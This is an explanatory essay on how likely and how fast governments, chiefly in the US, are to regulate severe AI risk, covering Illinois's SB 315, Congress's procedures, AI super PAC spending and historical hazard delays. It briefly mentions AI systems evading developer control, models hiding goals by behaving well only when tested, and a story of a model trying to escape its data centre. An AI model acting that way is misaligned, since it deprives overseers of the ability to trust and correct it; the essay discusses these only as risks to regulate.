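# How likely and how fast governments are to act on AI risk, and how to weigh near-term odds against the long run

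## What counts as government action on AI risk, and how is its speed measured?

Government action on AI risk is the use of public authority to change what AI companies build, test, release or disclose, so that their systems are less likely to cause severe harm. *Advanced AI Governance*, a literature review from the Institute for Law & AI, defines the wider field to include norms and institutions as well as laws. Forecasters need a narrower target, usually a binding rule on frontier developers. A binding rule is a legal duty backed by penalties, and frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. At the start of December 2026, the United States has no comprehensive federal rule of that kind, but three states have enacted one. A new Congress with Democratic majorities in both chambers convenes in January 2027.

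### The risks in question

Severe AI risk covers large-scale misuse, such as getting a model's help with a biological weapon. It also covers loss of control, in which a system acts against its operators' wishes and they cannot stop it, and catastrophic accidents, in which a system does enormous damage that nobody intended. In CBS News' *Illinois Gov. JB Pritzker calls for federal AI regulations*, Scott Wisor, policy director of the Secure AI Project, divides these risks into two categories, malicious use and systems that do not act as their developers intended.

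Statutes need exact definitions of AI risk. Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. Some press accounts wrongly give the damage figure as $1 million. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out, with no meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it; or evading the control of its developer or user. The definition excludes information that is publicly accessible elsewhere in much the same form, as well as falls in the value of a company's shares.

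Most of what politicians call AI policy falls outside that definition. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a law firm survey, lists data centres, workers' welfare and civil rights beside frontier model safety as likely business for 2027. It also reports that voters passed more than 40 ballot measures in November to restrict data centres, and that the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a permitting bill that deals partly with data centres' electricity costs. Such a bill can become law without reducing the danger from a misused or uncontrolled model, and so can bills on deepfakes and child safety. In Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026), Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative from Utah, argues for dividing the work along this line, leaving children's online safety, deepfakes and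 fraud to the states while Washington handles catastrophic risks that cross state borders.

So a raw count of AI laws is a poor measure of government action on severe risk. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025 and 131 enacted. Yet when Illinois enacted SB 315 in July 2026, it was only the third state with a comprehensive frontier safety law, after California and New York, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Some measures are also hard to classify. Export controls on AI chips affect who can train a powerful model, but lawmakers justify them mostly by citing rivalry with China, so two careful forecasters could disagree about whether to count them.

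### Forms of action, from weakest to strongest

Statements and summits are the easiest actions for a government to take. They can show where policy is heading, but they are not legally binding. The White House's National Policy Framework for AI, released in March 2026, belongs at this level because it is a set of recommendations to Congress and, as Sheppard's *The Machine Learning Curve* (2026) points out, is non-binding.

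In a voluntary commitment, named companies at least promise specific things. In September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google, xAI and Nvidia agreed to a White House accord that asks the companies to set up internal monitoring teams, use external auditors and have a board committee oversee the results. CBS News describes it as a nonbinding pledge. A company that abandons such a pledge risks embarrassment and perhaps worse relations with the White House, but not a fine.

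An executive order has legal force, mainly over the government itself. The president tells agencies how to use powers and money that Congress has given them, and a later president can revoke the order with a signature. An order can also work against regulation. Executive Order 14365, of December 2025, directed the attorney general to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and it made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of a federal broadband fund. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, argues in Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) that the president has no authority to eliminate state laws this way. But an agency can bind companies without a new statute where Congress has already delegated the power. For example, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame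 and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department issued an interim rule on 16 November 2026 aimed at Chinese developers who rented restricted chips through overseas data centres.

State laws put duties on companies, backed by fines. They can have effects outside the state, because a developer has little reason to build a separate model for one state. Lawmakers estimate that California, New York and Illinois together make up about 40% of the US AI market. But state laws are vulnerable to preemption, in which a federal law displaces state law. A federal statute applies nationwide, can create a new regulator, and can either override state laws or leave stricter ones in place.

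International agreements come last because they can stop a company from escaping a rule by moving, and because a government that joins one gives up some of its freedom to change course. But an agreement usually applies to companies only through domestic law, and inspection may be weak or missing. The order roughly ranks how much each form could do, but a state law with a working enforcement office may well change more behaviour than a treaty without one.

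### One law, several speeds

Action usually starts with attention (hearings, polls and speeches), followed by a bill. Three dates follow: enactment, when the bill becomes law; entry into force, when the law begins to apply; and enforcement, when an authority first uses it against someone. These dates can be far apart, as with SB 315.

| Stage of SB 315 | Date | Distance from the first AI text |
|---|---|---|
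| Senator files the bill number, as a placeholder | 24 January 2025 | 15 months before |
| Sponsor files the AI text as an amendment | 11 May 2026 | 0 |
| Senate passes it, 52–5 | 21 May 2026 | 10 days |
| Passage through both houses complete | 29 May 2026 | 18 days |
| Governor signs | 6 July 2026 | 8 weeks |
| Act takes effect | 1 January 2027 | nearly 8 months |
| Safety frameworks and annual audits begin | 1 January 2028 | nearly 20 months |
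| First annual state report falls due | 1 January 2029 | nearly 32 months |
| First penalty | unknown | unknown |

The legislative dates come from LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), a bill tracker's record, and they show how heavily the measured speed depends on the starting point. The bill began in January 2025 under the title "BUSINESS-TECH" and sat untouched for more than a year. Then the Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* replaced everything after the enacting clause with the AI act. Illinois took 17 months to legislate if the count starts when the bill got its number, but eight weeks if it starts with the amendment.

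Eight weeks makes the process look faster than it was, though. OpenAI was already discussing the subject with a state Senate committee in April, and the text borrowed heavily from the California and New York laws, which those states' governors had signed in late 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the bill. Dougherty (2026), in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, reports one real dispute, over the audits. The industry coalition TechNet said they would force private auditors to make subjective judgments without national standards. Five Republican senators voted no, and the House vote was 110 to 0. A legislature writing new rules against the opposition of a united industry would probably take longer. Tracking a single bill can also make a government look slower than it is. The Illinois General Assembly's *AI Safety Measures Act* (2026), a separate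 bill numbered SB 3312 with the same title as SB 315, went back to a Senate committee on 22 May, the day after SB 315 passed the Senate, so anyone tracking only SB 3312 would have recorded a failure.

The choice of end date matters just as much when measuring speed. SB 315 applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations (a hundred trillion trillion), and its heavier duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. From January 2027, these large developers must file a disclosure statement with the state's emergency management agency before they develop or run a frontier model in Illinois. Developers must also report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, or within 24 if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The large developers don't have to publish and follow a safety framework or hire an independent auditor every year until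 January 2028. Dougherty's report of the signing mistakenly gives 2028 as the date the whole law takes effect. If a catastrophe occurred in 2027, the law signed in July 2026 would already require disclosure statements and incident reports, but not audits.

Enforcement may come much later or never. Only the Illinois attorney general can sue for the act's main civil penalties, which run up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. The act gives private citizens no right to sue.

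A forecast can be right that a law will be enacted but wrong about whether it will take effect or when it will be enforced. Colorado's AI Act of 2024 was due to take effect on 30 June 2026, but in May 2026 the state repealed it and replaced it with a narrower law, with most duties starting in January 2027. The original "will never take effect" (Jones Walker, *The Colorado AI Law You Prepared For Is Gone*, 2026). Enforcement of the new law may also start later than January. Legal 500's *Automated Decisions* (2026) describes a court order that leaves the law valid but bars the state's attorney general from enforcing it until 14 days after a judge rules on a request for an injunction. The plaintiff need not file that request until Colorado has finished writing its rules. The 2024 act dealt with discrimination in automated decisions rather than severe risk, but the same sequence could happen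 to any law.

### How a federal bill becomes law

A bill in the US Congress normally goes first to a committee, whose chair strongly influences whether it gets a hearing or a vote. Most bills never leave committee. In the House of Representatives, a simple majority can then pass the bill. In the Senate, a minority can block a vote by prolonging debate, which is called a filibuster, and ending debate normally takes 60 of the 100 senators. The Congressional Research Service's *Filibusters and Cloture in the Senate* explains that most bills face this obstacle at least twice, once on the motion to take up the bill and once on the bill itself. Each vote to end debate usually can't happen until the second day of session after sixteen senators file for it, so opponents can use up scarce floor time even when they are going to lose.

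The president then has 10 days, excluding Sundays, to sign or veto. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, and the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* notes that successful overrides are rare, so Congress typically has to accommodate the president's position earlier in the process. The November elections gave Democrats 56 Senate seats and at least 259 in the House, by Lau and colleagues' count at the start of December. That leaves them four Senate votes short of ending a filibuster and, if every member votes, 11 short of an override in the Senate and up to 31 short in the House.

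Sponsors try to get round some of this by attaching their proposals to bills that Congress has to pass every year, chiefly government funding and the defence authorisation act. A president who vetoes one of these to kill a single clause loses the rest of the bill too. Sponsors often try this in the lame-duck session, the weeks between a November election and the new Congress in January, because departing members still vote and any unfinished bill expires when the old Congress ends. In the current lame-duck session, the AI proposal that could pass this way is a set of chip-export restrictions, which supporters want in the defence bill.

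Government action can stall at different stages in other systems. In the European Union, the Commission proposes a law, and the European Parliament and the Council of member-state governments must agree on a common text. The law may then apply in stages over several years. In China, the national legislature passes statutes, but most AI rules so far have come from the Cyberspace Administration and other agencies, which can publish a draft for comment and then issue the final version without a legislative vote.

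### What a forecast has to specify

"Will the United States regulate AI by 2028?" is too vague to answer usefully, because a child-safety law would count on one reading and the Commerce Department's chip rule already counts on another. A more usable question might be whether a federal statute will be in force by 31 December 2028 that requires developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations to undergo independent audits, with fines for those who refuse. The probability would be higher if the statute only had to be enacted by then. It would rise again, probably by more, if the statute had to require incident reports instead of audits.

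People most often leave out how strict a measure is. Federal proposals range from disclosure to a pause on advanced AI development, so a single percentage for "regulation" combines measures that have almost nothing in common politically. An audit requirement can also be less strict than it sounds. Wisor, who helped shape SB 315, told Dougherty that its auditors check whether a company has followed its own safety framework. A company could therefore pass the audit and still release something dangerous.

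Even a well-specified question can be the wrong one for the decision at hand. Whether a law will pass this session depends on seat counts, committee chairs, the calendar and one president's veto. McDaniel (2026), in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, found that lawmakers were more willing to regulate in September but that regulation might not come quickly, and the National Law Review expects that many proposals may not become law before the 2028 election cycle. Both are judgments about the next couple of years. Where regulation is heading over ten or twenty years depends on things that change more slowly, such as what AI systems can do, whether they cause visible harm, what voters expect, and which institutions exist. The current president's veto power lasts only until January 2029, so it is almost no help in predicting regulation in 2036.

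People confuse these questions in both directions. A law can have poor odds in every session of Congress and good odds over ten of them, so deadlock now doesn't prove, as some think, that governments will never act. Others are confident that regulation is coming eventually and conclude that it will come in time, but the danger could arrive first. A law passed soon also doesn't always lead to stricter rules in the long run. One federal proposal would stop states from regulating AI development for three years, and Keith quotes Fiefia's objection: "Three years is a lifetime in AI." Anyone forecasting whether Congress will pass a law this session would count a weak national statute with a clause like that as a success, even if it left frontier developers with fewer duties than the states had already given them.

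## Why might governments be slow or unwilling to act?

People who expect little from governments on AI risk tend to say either that governments can't act quickly enough, even if they want to, or that the people in power don't want to act. The difference matters for a forecast because an election can replace unwilling leaders but does little to speed up a Congress in which most bills die in committee. Most of the arguments are also better reasons to expect delay than to expect that no law will ever pass.

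### Can the law keep up with the technology?

Larry Downes described the pacing problem in *The Laws of Disruption* (2009). He starts from the premises that technology improves exponentially and that laws change in small steps that each take years. If both are true, the gap between what companies can build and what the law covers keeps widening, and new rules are out of date when they arrive.

David Collingridge described a different difficulty in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young, governments could change its course easily, but nobody knows enough about its effects to justify doing so. By the time the harms are obvious, businesses and users depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. A parliament that could pass a law overnight would avoid the pacing problem but still face Collingridge's dilemma, because it wouldn't know what the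 law should require.

Many European specialists expect governments to fall behind AI. *Governing rapid technological change* (Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues, 2025) reports on a Policy Delphi begun in mid-2024, a survey in several rounds that maps disagreements among experts. Of the 203 people invited from universities, think tanks, industry and EU institutions, 29 took part, 22 of them in the first round. In that round, 81% thought it likely or very likely that AI would develop too fast over the next ten years for governments to keep up, leaving gaps in regulation. The rest were neutral.

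That 81% is about 18 people, and only two respondents in the round worked in industry. The question was about gaps, and a government can regulate a great deal and still leave gaps. The panel was more pessimistic about strict rules, with only 9% thinking it likely that governments would severely restrict larger and more capable models within the next few years.

One respondent disputed the claim that regulation always lags innovation, calling it an old argument that isn't universally true. On this view, a well-written law sets out what society expects, and new technology has to fit it. This is a good reply for general duties, such as a duty not to help people build biological weapons, which applies to any model however its developer trained it. But the Illinois law, SB 315, applies only above 10^26 computing operations, and that threshold will become outdated if developers learn to build equally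 dangerous models with less computing power. The usual remedy is to let an agency update the details, but an agency without money and staff will probably leave the old threshold in place. In the second round of the survey, 78% of respondents thought such updates important for keeping the EU's AI Act current, and 84% said the same of money and staff for enforcement.

Collingridge advised favouring decisions that are easy to correct later. Disclosure and incident-reporting rules fit that advice, since they cost little and produce the information that lawmakers lack. They help less against loss of control, where the first conclusive evidence might be the catastrophe itself. Waiting has drawbacks even for ordinary harms. Some of Ojanen and colleagues' respondents pointed out that the AI Act took years to draft and many people still thought it rushed. But they also said that a market can settle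 into an unsafe state that is harder to change.

### Who pays for regulation, and who lobbies against it?

Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that small groups with a lot at stake organise more easily than large groups whose members each have a little at stake. His argument applies to AI if a binding rule would cost a few companies a great deal and give everyone else a somewhat lower chance of catastrophe. The companies would then have a good reason to pay lobbyists and hardly anyone else would, so lawmakers would hear mostly from the companies. According to *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, a forum post, industry had seven times as many meetings with the European Commission on AI as civil society did in 2023. But meetings show access, not necessarily influence, and the EU adopted the AI Act the following year.

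The 2026 US elections are a better test because the sums are public. Two networks of super PACs, which can spend unlimited amounts on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates, fought over AI policy. Leading the Future launched in August 2025, and Public First followed months later to counter it (Sledge 2026, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*). The table's totals come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, which got Public First's total from the group itself. Two races involving Leading the Future's candidates were still uncalled at the time.

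| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light federal regulation | Stricter regulation |
| Prominent donors | Investor Marc Andreessen; OpenAI president Greg Brockman | Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei |
| Spending in the cycle | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Spending on Alex Bores's primary | $8 million against him | $15 million for him |
| Backed candidates who won | 41 of 48 | 10 of 17 |

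Bores, who wrote New York's frontier AI law, lost the Democratic primary for a Manhattan congressional seat in June. Sledge, using federal filings, puts the two networks' combined spending on him at $21.3 million, slightly less than the total of NDTV Profit's figures. That was about 42% of their primary spending. The industry doesn't have to win many races if one legislator's defeat can deter others from regulating AI, and other state politicians with federal ambitions will have noticed this one.

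Leading the Future's 85% success rate is weak evidence of its influence, because many of its candidates were in safe seats and would have won anyway. Days before the election, Sledge found that only 5% of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. The most expensive attempt to change a general-election result was for Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, who lost in a state that Trump had carried by 18 points in 2024. Leading the Future spent more than $4.1 million on her by NDTV Profit's count, while *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler) gives $4.8 million, spent through a linked super PAC. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reports that most Republicans with AI super PAC backing lost. That is hard to reconcile with Leading the Future's 41 wins out of 48 unless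 she is counting a narrower group, such as candidates who received help in the general election.

From Olson's argument, we would expect opponents of regulation to spend more, but of these two networks Public First spent more. That is because one frontier developer's leaders want stricter rules than another's do and are rich enough to pay for a campaign, not because the general public got organised. (Anthropic itself has given millions to a nonprofit associated with Public First, on condition that none of it goes to elections.) If the developers' interests aligned again, much of the money for stricter rules could disappear. The two networks account for only part of the tech money. Miller and colleagues count $116 million from Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz and $50 million from Brockman and his wife, mostly for Republicans, although some of that presumably passed through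 Leading the Future.

It's also unclear what the donors got for their money. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, now Florida's governor-elect, who then came out in favour of state AI regulation. Ben McAdams of Utah, one of its main beneficiaries, has called for federal guardrails. After the Bores race, OpenAI's employees objected so strongly that Brockman backed out of a planned $25 million donation. Alex Jacquez, a former Biden adviser quoted in NDTV Profit's syndicated story, expects members of Congress to fear voters on AI more than they fear pro-AI spending. He works for a progressive advocacy group and so has a motive to say this, but the industry's retreat from contested races is consistent with his view.

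### How many people can block a bill?

Lobbyists who only want to stop a bill have an easier job than those who want to pass one. Democrats will have 56 Senate seats, and Jesse Hunt, Leading the Future's spokesman, said after the election that "AI regulation cannot pass without 60 votes in the Senate."

A bill can be likely to pass every stage and still be more likely to fail than to become law, because it has to pass all of them. Suppose a bill has to get through a House committee, the full House, a Senate committee, a filibuster and the president, and has an 80% chance at each. If the five outcomes are independent, its overall chance is 0.8⁵, or about 33%.

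The main weakness of this calculation is that the outcomes aren't independent. A deal between the president and the leaders of both parties might settle all five at once, which would bring the overall chance close to 80%. Attaching the text to a bill that Congress must pass has a similar effect. Counting hurdles is therefore a poor guide when a crisis or a bargain has brought in the leadership, though it works well for a bill that its sponsors push alone. Veto points also protect existing rules, making it just as hard for Congress to cancel the states' AI laws.

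Rivalry between congressional committees is another obstacle. AI affects commerce, science, security and the courts, and the chair of each committee involved has reason to keep a share of the subject. In FedScoop's *House Democrats plot to make Trump’s science cuts ‘more difficult’*, Zoe Lofgren, who is poised to lead the House science committee, names AI as one of her three legislative priorities. A select committee, which draws members from several committees, is one way around the rivalry. The Center for American Progress' *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance* favours a joint select committee, with members from both chambers, to address the danger of AI systems that automate AI research.

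To protect their own jurisdictions, some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against a select panel, according to a November report by the news site Semafor that Lau and colleagues cite. In October, Hakeem Jeffries, who is set to become speaker, had declined to rule a panel out. In the Senate, Chris Van Hollen backed a joint committee but lost the Democratic leadership contest on 1 December to Chuck Schumer, who hasn't said where he stands. The House should decide soon, because it sets up select committees through the rules package it adopts when it convenes in January, according to the National Law Review's *Congressional Oversight Following the Midterm Elections*.

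Losing the panel might not matter much. Select committees often can investigate but can't send a bill to the floor, so ordinary committees would probably have had to approve any bill anyway. Meanwhile, more than two dozen House members from both parties have formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans to help write bills. A caucus has no formal power over legislation, but it can get members of rival committees to agree on a text.

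### Would regulation hand the lead to China?

Some opponents of regulation accept that AI is dangerous but argue that restraint would be worse. They say that whoever builds the most capable systems first will gain a large military and economic advantage, and that domestic rules would slow American companies but not Chinese ones. Supporters of a ten-year ban on state AI laws made this case in 2025, warning that the United States might otherwise lose the race. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) calls this position the "Regulation Sacrifice" and says it assumes that a lead will last, that cutting safety rules makes development substantially faster, and that the extra speed does more for national security than the lost safeguards would have.

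Abiri's main evidence against a lasting lead is that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from nine to two percent in thirteen months. That comparison ended in early 2025, and the gap could widen again. Even if it stays small, someone who believes in the race can reply that losing a few months matters more when rivals are only months behind. This holds only if a brief lead at the right moment is enough to secure a permanent advantage, for instance because the leader's AI systems then speed up its own research. Nobody has either shown that this would happen or ruled it out.

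The evidence that rules slow companies down is thin. Abiri argues that clear rules often help innovation by reducing uncertainty, and he cites a 2017 review by Antoine Dechezleprêtre and Misato Sato, which concluded that environmental regulation generally had small effects on competitiveness. Environmental rules such as car emissions standards are a loose analogy for audits of AI models, though. When Ojanen and colleagues asked a panel whether EU regulation would hinder innovation and drive companies abroad, 46% called it unlikely, 19% likely and 36% neither likely nor unlikely. The effect surely depends on the rule. Filing incident reports takes up a few employees' time, whereas a pause on training more advanced models would stop that work altogether, so the race argument has real force against a pause but almost none against disclosure.

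The value of extra speed is the hardest of the three assumptions to test. Deregulation makes the country safer only if the expected gain from a longer lead is bigger than the expected loss from weaker safeguards. Abiri thinks the loss is bigger at every time horizon. He says deregulation leaves countries open to cyberattacks and disinformation in the near term, then spreads the ability to make biological weapons, and eventually leads companies to deploy systems they can't control. But he can't measure the chance of those outcomes, and his opponents can't measure the chance that China would gain a decisive advantage, so the dispute depends on how likely each side considers the outcome it fears.

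Politicians don't apply the argument about racing China consistently. In December 2025, Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws, and his administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. Lau and colleagues report that by May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, although none had shipped. A government that put the race first would hardly have approved these sales. China also has binding AI rules, so America would not be restraining itself against an unregulated rival. The argument is weak, but it can still win votes, and the number of legislators who believe it matters more to a short-run forecast than whether it is true.

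### What happens when the president is opposed?

The current White House's allies tried to stop state AI laws through Congress before the White House tried to do so on its own authority. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill containing a ten-year ban on state AI regulation. The ban then failed in the Senate, as Axios (2025) describes. Some Republicans valued their own states' AI rules, and some objected that the ban put popular internet grants at risk. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, agreed on a weaker version with Ted Cruz, the chair of the Commerce Committee, but then abandoned the deal and moved to strike the ban. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to strike it on 1 July. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote* quotes Maria Cantwell, the amendment's Democratic co-sponsor, as saying that "we can’t just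 run over good state consumer protection laws".

The margin probably exaggerates how strongly senators felt. A weaker ban had come close to succeeding, and Blackburn had agreed to it, but once the deal collapsed few senators had any reason to be on the losing side. Voting to leave the states alone also doesn't mean supporting federal rules. But the vote does show that the industry's preferred policy can fail badly even in a Republican-controlled Congress.

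Trump signed Executive Order 14365 five months later, on 11 December 2025. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), cites the president's authority under the Constitution and existing law, the only authority he had because Congress had refused to pass the ban. AI Law Wiki's page of the same title describes the aim as a uniform and "minimally burdensome" national framework. In February 2026 the White House sent a letter opposing Utah's HB 286, a bill by Republican representative Doug Fiefia that would have required frontier developers to publish safety plans. In March the administration returned to Congress with its non-binding policy framework.

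The results through mid-2026 split along party lines. Utah, a Republican state, did not enact a comprehensive frontier safety law, though it's hard to say how much the White House letter contributed, since most bills fail anyway. Illinois enacted SB 315 nearly seven months after the executive order, and all three states that now have such a law have Democratic governors. Presidential pressure therefore seems to work mainly on the president's own party. That limits its reach after November, when Democrats took full control of six more state governments.

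The White House accord of September 2026 could help or hurt the chances of a binding law. Opponents of such a law can now say that the companies already do what it would require. Supporters can answer that companies which have accepted external auditors will find it hard to call external audits unworkable, as the industry coalition TechNet more or less did in Illinois. The accord's effect will probably depend largely on whether the companies keep to it, which the public may never learn because it is voluntary.

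The president's main way to block federal legislation is the veto. MeriTalk's *Democrats Eye Stronger AI Oversight in 120th Congress* reports that Trump, who recently declared himself "100% in favor" of superintelligence, could resist sweeping legislation. Congress can still hold hearings and investigate companies without his agreement. Some Republicans may also support particular measures, such as Josh Hawley of Missouri, who has introduced a bill to make AI developers liable for harm.

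### Why do popular reforms stall?

Public support for regulating AI may not lead to regulation, because majorities often fail to get what they want. In *Only Politics Can Prevent Extinction*, a LessWrong post, Kuperman (2026) responds to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who thinks that only strict global regulation can prevent AI from causing human extinction. Kuperman asks how such a law could pass without a political movement behind it. He argues that Congress doesn't reliably pass even popular laws unless inaction threatens its members' re-election. Majorities of Americans have supported legal marijuana since 2013, he writes, but the drug is still illegal under federal law. A plurality has wanted to end the embargo on Cuba since 1999, but it remains in place.

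Kuperman's examples support a narrower claim than the one he makes. Opponents of ending the Cuba embargo included Florida voters who cared about it far more than most of the majority did, so that case is more about how strongly voters care than how many there are on each side. Marijuana is a closer match for AI because most of the change came from the states, many of which legalised the drug while Congress did nothing. Kuperman also lists only popular reforms that failed, so his cases can't show how often popular reforms succeed. He wrote the post to promote a presidential run by the philanthropist Dustin Moskovitz, which gives him a reason to play down routes that don't involve elections.

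His argument can be tested, because the November elections created some of the electoral pressure he says was missing. If the incoming Congress still does nothing, that would suggest that vetoes and filibusters matter more than he allows.

### How slow were governments on older hazards?

Kuperman's third example is asbestos, one of several hazards that people often cite as proof that governments ignore danger for decades. The dates below are for the United States, except the last ozone date, which is for developed countries.

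| Hazard | Early strong evidence | First national rule | Broader control | Years from evidence to each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoking | 1950: studies link it to lung cancer | 1965: Congress requires warning labels | 2009: federal regulator gains power over tobacco | 15 and 59 |
| Leaded petrol | 1924: refinery workers die of lead poisoning | 1973: regulator orders a gradual reduction | 1996: ban for road vehicles | 49 and 72 |
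| Asbestos | 1964: study finds cancers in insulation workers | 1971: workplace exposure limit | 2024: ban on chrysotile, a common type | 7 and 60 |
| Ozone-depleting chemicals | 1974: chemists predict damage to the ozone layer | 1978: ban on most aerosol uses | 1996: production of the main chemicals ends | 4 and 22 |

The first national rule came a median of 11 years after the evidence, while broader control took between 22 and 72 years. This gap is a reason to be careful with the phrase "government action". A warning label on cigarette packets counted as action in 1965, but companies went on selling a lethal product to millions of people.

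Changing the start date for leaded petrol alone moves the median a good deal. The count starts in 1924, when few people had evidence that exhaust fumes were poisoning the general public. In 1965 the geochemist Clair Patterson published a strong case that industry had contaminated the whole environment with lead. Counting from then cuts the delay for leaded petrol from 49 years to 8 and the median from 11 years to 7.5. The end dates also leave out earlier attempts to act. Asbestos regulation was slow partly because the government's first attempt failed. The Environmental Protection Agency banned most asbestos products in 1989, but a federal court threw out most of the ban two years later.

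Ozone is the most encouraging case for people who want early action on AI, because it shows that governments can act on a scientific prediction. When the United States banned most aerosol uses of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in 1978, nobody had yet observed the damage to the ozone layer that Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland had predicted. The hole over Antarctica only became public in 1985, and two years later governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which committed them to cutting CFC production. Action was easier because a handful of companies made most CFCs, aerosol makers had cheap alternatives, and DuPont, the largest producer, came to support international limits.

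Frontier AI also has few producers, and some of them support regulation. But no safe substitute can do the same job as a frontier AI model, whereas chemical companies could offer safe substitutes for the ozone-depleting chemicals in refrigerators and spray cans. Those chemicals were a small part of DuPont's business, while AI models are nearly all of OpenAI's. Atmospheric chemists could also measure ozone loss and trace its cause, but AI researchers still disagree about how likely a catastrophe is. This suggests that disclosure rules, which are a small burden on developers, could follow the ozone pattern, and that limits on what developers may build would take longer.

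The other three hazards resemble AI less. Tobacco, lead and asbestos injured people for decades before laws adequately restricted them, and during that time both the evidence and the number of victims with a reason to demand action grew. There may be no such period with severe AI risk, so governments could lack the pressure that eventually made them act in the past. But tobacco companies spent years denying that their product was dangerous, while several leaders of AI companies say openly that theirs might be.

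All four cases are also a biased sample. People remember tobacco and asbestos because the delay killed so many, and they forget hazards that regulators dealt with early because little harm followed. A list of famous failures will therefore make governments look slower than they usually are. The four cases also leave out false alarms, and legislators who hear a warning about AI don't yet know whether it is one. A fair estimate would need a list of warnings drawn up before anyone knew how they would turn out.

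Even the shortest delay in the table would be long for AI. Four years before December 2026, OpenAI had just released ChatGPT.

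## How much has attention to AI risk risen, and what does attention predict?

Delay is more dangerous when nobody is paying attention to the problem. Before 2023, many of the people most worried about AI expected politicians and the public to overlook the danger until it was too late. Attention to AI has since risen a great deal by almost every measure, but much of it is about electricity, jobs and distrust of technology companies. Congress has also paid close attention to AI for years without passing a comprehensive law on frontier developers.

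### Would society sleep through the danger?

Yudkowsky argued in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) that no event would make it common knowledge that the time to act had come. Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it and knows that everyone else does too. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means a system about as capable as a person at most intellectual work.

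Yudkowsky's argument starts from an experiment that Bibb Latané and John Darley published in 1968, in which students filled out a questionnaire while smoke poured into the room. A student sitting alone responded to the smoke 75% of the time, but a student sitting with two actors who feigned indifference responded only 10% of the time. Yudkowsky thinks the students were less afraid of wasting effort than of looking foolish, so each checked how the others were reacting. A fire alarm is often weaker evidence of a fire than smoke is, but it works because it makes leaving socially acceptable.

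Yudkowsky expected that experts could always explain away the signs of approaching AGI. When the computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, for example, people mostly learned that chess was easier to automate than they had thought. He expected any public panic to be unrelated to how close AGI was and "focused on relatively trivial dangers". He was writing mainly against researchers who wanted to put off safety work, but the argument also applies to legislators, who have even more reason to fear looking foolish.

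In November 2023 Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher, called the belief that society would ignore the risk "the assumption of an inattentive humanity" and argued that that year's events had already proved it wrong. President Biden had signed an executive order on AI safety, Britain had hosted an international summit, and prominent scientists had signed a statement about the risk of extinction. These responses came when AI had done little harm, so Barnett expected much stronger ones once it did more.

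He gave three reasons. First, people think ahead and often rely on well-informed experts. Second, AI would improve noticeably over years instead of suddenly, leaving time to study how models fail. Third, people naturally want AI not to kill everyone, so the concern would spread without much help.

Barnett then made a checkable forecast, giving a 60–90% probability that before 2035 the United States would adopt AI safety rules with sensible requirements for uncovering deception in the most powerful models. If AI transformed the world before 2035, he put the range at 75–94%. Deception here means a model hiding its goals or abilities, for instance by behaving well only when it detects a test. Sensible tests would include putting a model in a simulated situation, questioning it after altering its internal weights, or using a second model as a lie detector.

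The philosopher Stefan Schubert had made a similar case in *Sleepwalk bias, self-defeating predictions and existential risk* (2016), arguing that people who predict disasters tend to underrate how hard others will work to avoid them. He later applied this to a story by Marius Hobbhahn, an AI safety researcher. In the story, someone uses an AI model to make a virus that kills about 1,000 people, another model tries to escape its data centre, and the public forgets such events as quickly as it forgets an oil spill. Schubert thought the comparison was wrong because people understand oil spills and don't expect one to lead to many more, whereas harm from a new technology that gets more powerful every year would make them fear what comes next.

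Several people who commented on Barnett's argument thought he had drawn the wrong lesson from 2023. One pointed out that the year's measures happened because people worried about AI safety had worked hard for them. Another replied that China had regulated recommendation algorithms and deepfakes, and the EU had drafted its AI Act, with little influence from that community. Both can be right. Governments will regulate AI without pressure from people who fear a catastrophe, but the resulting rules may have little to do with catastrophes.

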